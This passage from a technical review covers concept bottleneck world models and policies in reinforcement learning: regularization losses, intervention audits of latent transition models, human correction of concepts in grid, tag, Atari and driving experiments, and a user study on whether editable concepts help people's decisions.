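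They also suspected that the models received too little training signal about the ball. If the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in an image, it accounts for only 0.1% of the pixels in an ordinary reconstruction loss. Their remedy, Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization, adds a second loss for the ball alone:

L = Σ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σ mₚ)

Here xₚ is the true value of pixel p, x̂ₚ is the predicted value, and mₚ is 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. The segmentation model SAM2 finds the ball in the training images. The loss is an average over the ball's pixels, so its strength doesn't depend on the ball's size. With a weight of 0.01, each of the ball's 4 pixels counts about 11 times as much as any other pixel. With a weight of 1, each counts about 1,000 times as much.

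Lu and colleagues trained all the world models on the same recorded games, then trained new policies on the images the models generated. The extra loss raised the average return from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21, which makes sense if its main problem is that it ignores actions.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for each model and kept the one with the highest return in the real game, while the comparison model had only one setting. The best weight also varied. Apart from STORM, they tested 24 combinations of model, weight and training data, and only 12 did better than training without the extra loss.

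The regulariser uses a concept to select the relevant pixels, but it doesn't give the model a human-readable value for "ball position". Lu and colleagues add that the regulariser suits things with a visible location and doesn't extend naturally to rules or physical mechanisms. "Has key" would be hard to train this way if the agent looks the same with and without the key.

### The intervention gap

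Return in Pong can show that something is wrong with a world model, but not which variable the model mishandles. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured which variables are mishandled in world models of simulated robots. These models have no concept bottleneck either, so Vakalis trained a linear probe, called a readout, to extract a chosen task variable from the latent state.

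The simpler of two measurements rolls the model forward under a given series of actions, reads out the task variables and compares them with what really happens. Vakalis applied it to five sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model trained on rewards, in a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. Returns fell as this transition error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, which means that only one neighbouring pair of the five models was out of order. The error in predicted rewards hardly varied. The largest model had some of the best reward predictions but the worst transition error, and its return collapsed.

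These five models show that a model can predict rewards well even when its transition is inaccurate. They all came from one training recipe, so they can't establish a general law. Training on rewards didn't prevent the problem. TD-MPC2 had a transition error of 0.84, compared with 0.38 for LeWorldModel, which learned from video of the same task without any rewards. The two models also differ in their inputs, so the gap may have other causes.

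A large error could mean that the latent state lacks the variable or that the model moves it wrongly. Vakalis's main audit separates these cases with three gates:

1. Capture: the readout has to recover the variable from real observations that it was not trained on.
2. Real-effect resolution: the environment runs from the same starting state with different actions. The readout has to detect the resulting difference in the real final observations.
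3. Propagation: the model runs from that starting state with the same actions. The audit compares the effect it predicts with the real effect.

Vakalis interprets the propagation gate only if a model passes the other two, because otherwise a bad readout could cause a failure. This gate has two reference points: a prediction that the actions have no effect, and an oracle that applies the readout to the real final observation to measure the error from the readout alone.

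The audit used effects after five steps. For the cheetah the variable was the speed of its torso, and for Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, it was the speed of the hinge. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative R² for predicted effects means that the model did worse than predicting no effect:

| Task and model | Training runs | Capture R² | Real-effect R² | Predicted-effect R² |
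|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | 5 | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On the cheetah, LeWorldModel's latent state contained the current speed, but the model badly mispredicted how actions would change it. The predicted change in its internal features as a whole was in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. However, the part that affects the speed readout was nearly uncorrelated with the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. This is enough to explain the very low R² scores. If the predicted effects are uncorrelated with the real ones and g times as large, the squared error is 1 + g² times that of predicting no effect, so R² is −g². Values of g from 1.7 to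 2.6 give an R² of −2.9 to −6.8.

PreJEPA, which predicts features from a pretrained image network, failed differently, predicting almost no effect from any action. On Finger Spin, two of the three LeWorldModel runs predicted effects that were partly right. All 11 models in the table did reliably worse than the oracle.

The cheetah result for LeWorldModel depends on an inaccurate readout, which recovered only 13% to 20% of the variation in real effects even from real observations. The readout was much better on Finger Spin, where only one run in three did worse than predicting no effect, so the extreme failure on the cheetah may not be typical. The comparison with the oracle is more trustworthy because both sides use the same readout.

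LeWorldModel beat TD-MPC2 on the simpler measure but did very badly in the audit. This is possible because a model can predict outcomes accurately and still get the effect of an action wrong. Suppose the cheetah's speed will be 5.0 after one action and 5.2 after another, and a model predicts 5.1 and 5.0. Both predictions are within 4% of the true speeds, but they rank the slower action higher.

The results also depend on which states and actions the audit uses. When Vakalis tested LeWorldModel, PreJEPA and TD-MPC2 from the same starting states, no design was consistently better. LeWorldModel also no longer passed the real-effect gate on states from a trained policy.

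Disagreement among the five PreJEPA models, a measure of their uncertainty, correlated with their error when the actions resembled those of a trained policy (rank correlation 0.68) but not when the actions were random (0.03). Vakalis didn't test whether a model that passes the audit leads to higher returns.

### Running the audit on a concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck transition model, the named concept can replace the trained readout. For "door open" in the grid, the capture gate would compare the concept's value with the simulator's record on new images, using both accuracy and F1. The real-effect gate would run the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with "open" and once with "wait", and check that the encoder's outputs for the two final images differ. The propagation gate would then run both actions through the model.

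Suppose the test uses 100 states in which the agent faces the closed door, and it holds the key in 50 of them. "Open" then has a real effect in 50 cases:

| Model | Predicted effect of "open" | Total squared error | R² compared with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores actions | 0 every time | 50 | 0 |
| Thinks doors always open | 1 every time | 50 | 0 |
| Doesn't know about the key | 0.5 every time | 25 | 0.5 |
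| Correct | 1 with the key, 0 without | 0 | 1 |

A model that doesn't represent the key still scores 0.5, so the audit should also report separate scores for states with and without the key.

If the model has a residual or a memory vector, the audit should be repeated with a readout trained on the whole latent state. If that readout shows the door opening but the named concept doesn't, the model is carrying information about the door through a side channel. Holding the residual constant during the rollout would then show how much of the prediction depends on it.

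CBWM might not pass the capture gate. Its concept layer reads Dreamer's sampled codes and memory vector. In a separate test of DreamerV3, Vakalis found that the codes and the memory vector failed the capture gate at all four checkpoints, both separately and combined. Only the scores from which Dreamer computes its sampling probabilities passed every time. Training with concept labels may make the sampled codes carry more of the information, but nobody has tested this.

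The audit also depends on choosing a concept that the robot's actions can change. Almost nothing the robot does changes whether a bowl is in the scene, so an audit of that concept would have no effect to measure. "Grasped" would work better, because one run could close the gripper around the bowl and another could leave it open.

Paired actions still wouldn't show whether a concept tracks "has key" or a lamp that lights up when the agent has the key. To find out, the tester has to edit the starting state instead of the actions, for example by giving the agent the key and removing the bulb, and check whether the model still predicts that the door will open.

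## Correcting concepts by hand and what people gain

An overseer often can't edit the environment, but can edit the model's concepts when the encoder gets one wrong. Suppose the agent in the grid has the key and is standing at the locked door, but the encoder outputs "has key: no". A person notices the mistake and changes the value to "yes". If the transition reads only the concepts and the action, this one edit changes every later prediction that depends on the key:

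| Action | Prediction without the edit | Prediction with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No key, at door, door shut | Key, at door, door shut |
| Open | No key, at door, door shut | Key, at door, door open |
| Step right | No key, at door, door shut | Key, in the doorway, door open |

The transition also copies "has key" forward, so the model would predict that the agent can open a second locked door. If the person had set "door open" to true instead, the agent would still get through the first door, but the model would predict failure at the second. Some corrections need several edits. If the list records where the key lies, the person has to clear that value too, or the model will contain two keys.

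The edit doesn't retrain the encoder, which may make the same mistake on the next real image.

### When old information survives the edit

A model with a memory can undo the correction. As a simple example, suppose the memory holds its own estimate m of whether the door is open and updates it at each step:

m′ = w·c + (1 − w)·m

Here c is the named concept and w is the weight that the update gives it. The concept layer then rounds m′ to get the next value of c. Both start at 0, for a shut door, and a person sets c to 1:

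| w | Memory after 1 step | Door after 1 step | Memory after 2 steps | Door after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shut | 0 | Shut |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | Shut | 0.21 | Shut |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | Open | 0.84 | Open |

With a weight of 0.3, the door shuts again after one step, although no action closed it. With a weight of 0.6, the memory becomes consistent with the edit. A weight of 0 corresponds to CBWM if CBWM's recurrent network reads only the original latent state.

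A residual can undo a correction in the same way, and a person can't fix the residual by hand because nobody knows which of its numbers represent the door. Holding "door open" at true throughout the rollout only partly solves this. Predictions that use the residual may still be based on a shut door, and the model can no longer predict the door closing.

The closest measurements come from ordinary world models without named concepts. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three tasks. It edited each model's internal activations once, replacing them with the values that the real image would have produced, then let the model predict eight more steps on its own. The edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations, though the benefit shrank over time in five. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain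 from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

They also tested which part of DreamerV3's state preserved the correction. They edited the codes zₜ and left the memory hₜ unchanged. Restoring the codes to their unedited values one step later left most of the later benefit intact, but restoring the memory removed it. The correction therefore entered through the codes and persisted in the memory. A correction to a concept layer whose output never reaches the memory cannot persist this way.

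Editors that had to work out the correction without the real image did much worse. In 68 of 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the lasting benefit was smaller on test data than on validation data, and in 25 the edits helped on validation data but did harm on test data. Training one editor on its effects over the next four steps, instead of on the edited image alone, improved its results at steps 17 to 24 in six of nine cases. Researchers could try the same with concepts by setting some to their true values during training and penalising errors several steps later.

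A recurrent model may also have no fixed place for a fact. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) redirected a 12-step rollout with one edit along four directions of a 192-number memory. According to a follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (2026), such compact structure can move as the rollout continues, so a label attached to those four directions might be wrong a few steps later.

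### Correcting policies at run time

More evidence comes from concept-based policies, where a correction changes the agent's action and the environment determines what happens next. These results therefore don't show whether a transition model would carry a correction through its later predictions.

To test corrections, Ye and colleagues changed each discrete value in their agents' concepts with a probability of 20%. The reward fell greatly, then rose as they restored more concepts to their true values. In their DoorKey examples, correcting "door open" alone changed the agent's action.

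Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to defend a goal in a game of tag. Their five concepts covered whether an opponent was within range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the opponents' orientations and positions. One version of the policy used all five and nothing else. Another used only the first three, plus a residual. An algorithm with access to the true values corrected the concepts at every step:

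| Setting | Win rate without concepts | Five concepts | Five concepts, corrected | Three concepts and residual | Three concepts and residual, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

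Corrections helped most on the real robots, where differences in movement from the simulated robots caused many concept errors. The policy evidently still worked once it received the right concepts.

The lack of concepts for position and orientation in the version with a residual could explain most of the 0% in the last column. When Zabounidis and colleagues corrected only the other three concepts in the version without a residual, it won 20% of its games on the real robots, slightly less than with no corrections. The residual may also have contributed to the 0%, since nobody can correct the errors in it.

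Correcting more concepts didn't always help either. Correcting position and orientation gave a win rate of 80%, but correcting range and target as well reduced it to 60%. With 20 games per setting, the drop could be chance, though the extra corrections also made the policy's estimate of the attackers' strategy less accurate.

Overwriting a concept with a wrong value can show how much a policy relies on it. In Sun and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, forcing either of two concepts off reduced the agents' win rate from 100% to 0% over ten games, while forcing some other concepts on reduced it only to 90%. These results show that the concepts affect behaviour, but not that they are named correctly. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) used such edits to test whether agents were cooperating. Overwriting an agent's estimates about its teammates hurt the performance of teams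 that coordinated, and the method also exposed "lazy" agents that left the work to others.

### Correct concepts in a bad strategy

A policy can also fail when every concept is correct. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports an example with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which are policies for Atari games and have no transition model. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects and their properties, then uses functions people chose to calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree. In one situation in a skiing game, the tree steers right because the skier's signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

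People can guide a SCoBot by removing concepts that they consider irrelevant or by adding rewards based on concepts. Higher scores are better in every game:

| Game | Ordinary agent | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
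| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

SCoBots did about as well as the ordinary agents or better in most games, but the comparison favours them. They received nearly perfect object data from the games' memory, while the ordinary agents worked from pixels. The ordinary agents also did much better under an older version of the game settings, scoring 13,297 in Kangaroo.

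In Pong, the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the position of the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's program makes the enemy follow the ball, so their vertical positions have a correlation of 0.996. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible, both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of what the ordinary agents relied on had not revealed this dependence on the enemy, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

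Removing the enemy from the concept list and retraining fixed the problem, and the new agent could play whether or not the enemy was visible. Overwriting concepts at run time would not have addressed the cause, because the enemy's position was already correct and the policy was using it wrongly.

A transition model could make the same mistake by predicting the ball's path from the enemy's paddle. Removing the enemy wouldn't fix this, because the model has to predict the enemy too, and the ball does bounce off its paddle. It would probably be better to train the model on data in which the enemy sometimes doesn't follow the ball.

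Reading the concepts also doesn't guarantee that the first fix will work. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for being close to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a second reward, for speed.

### Concepts in imagined driving

Concepts can also guide what a world model generates. *Concept-Modulated Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Generalization* (Ketz and Pilly, 2022) does this for a simulated car, but with concepts that people neither defined nor set. The system disturbs parts of the camera image to find the regions that affect the agent's actions, then groups those regions into ten clusters. People can recognise some clusters from examples, such as one for oncoming obstacles.

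The transition model receives the action, an encoding of the whole image, and ten numbers that measure how close the image is to each cluster. These ten numbers, the concepts, are an extra input rather than a bottleneck, because the model also gets information about the image directly from the encoding.

Ketz and Pilly tested this on a situation missing from the original training data, a stationary car 10 metres ahead. They recorded one example at each of five starting points, and the agent practised in imagined continuations of those recordings. It then avoided collisions more often than an agent whose world model had no concepts, even from starting points without a recording. When the stationary car was only 5 metres away, it kept this advantage only at the starting points with recordings. In ordinary driving, the concepts made no clear difference.

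The recordings determined which situation the model imagined, and the concepts seem to have made the imagined continuations more useful. Someone could try to produce a scenario by raising the number for "oncoming obstacle", but Ketz and Pilly didn't test this. The image encoding might counteract such an edit, as a memory can.

### Whether concepts help people decide

In most of these experiments, researchers or algorithms made the corrections, and they knew the right answers. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested ordinary people with concept-based classifiers. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 participants distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of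 which the model classified eight correctly, and received one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. For sparrows, only the versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but they weren't significantly better than the answer alone.

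The most encouraging result for overseers is that when the model got an email wrong, people who could see the concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly better than with the answer alone. Those who chose to edit may have been more motivated, although excluding the people who never edited made no such difference for emails.

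People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they left most errors in place. They changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails. Because most concept values are right, even a low rate of mistaken edits can add more errors than the correct edits remove. If 8 of 100 values were wrong, roughly the error rate of CBWM's concepts, people editing at the sparrow rates would fix 2.6 values and spoil 4.6. Their edits would reduce errors only if more than about 13% of the values were wrong. Some participants may have changed correct values just to see how the answer would change, so this calculation probably overstates the harm.

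These results support only a modest version of the claim that readable concepts make a model useful to its overseers. People did better with concepts than with no help, but much of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. The concepts helped most when people could easily check them and did so.

Overseeing a transition model would probably be harder. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to avoid overloading people, whereas a 16-step rollout with DoorKey's 12 concepts contains 192 values. The person would also be checking predictions about states that nobody can observe yet, and a mistaken edit at an early step could make the predictions at all later steps wrong.
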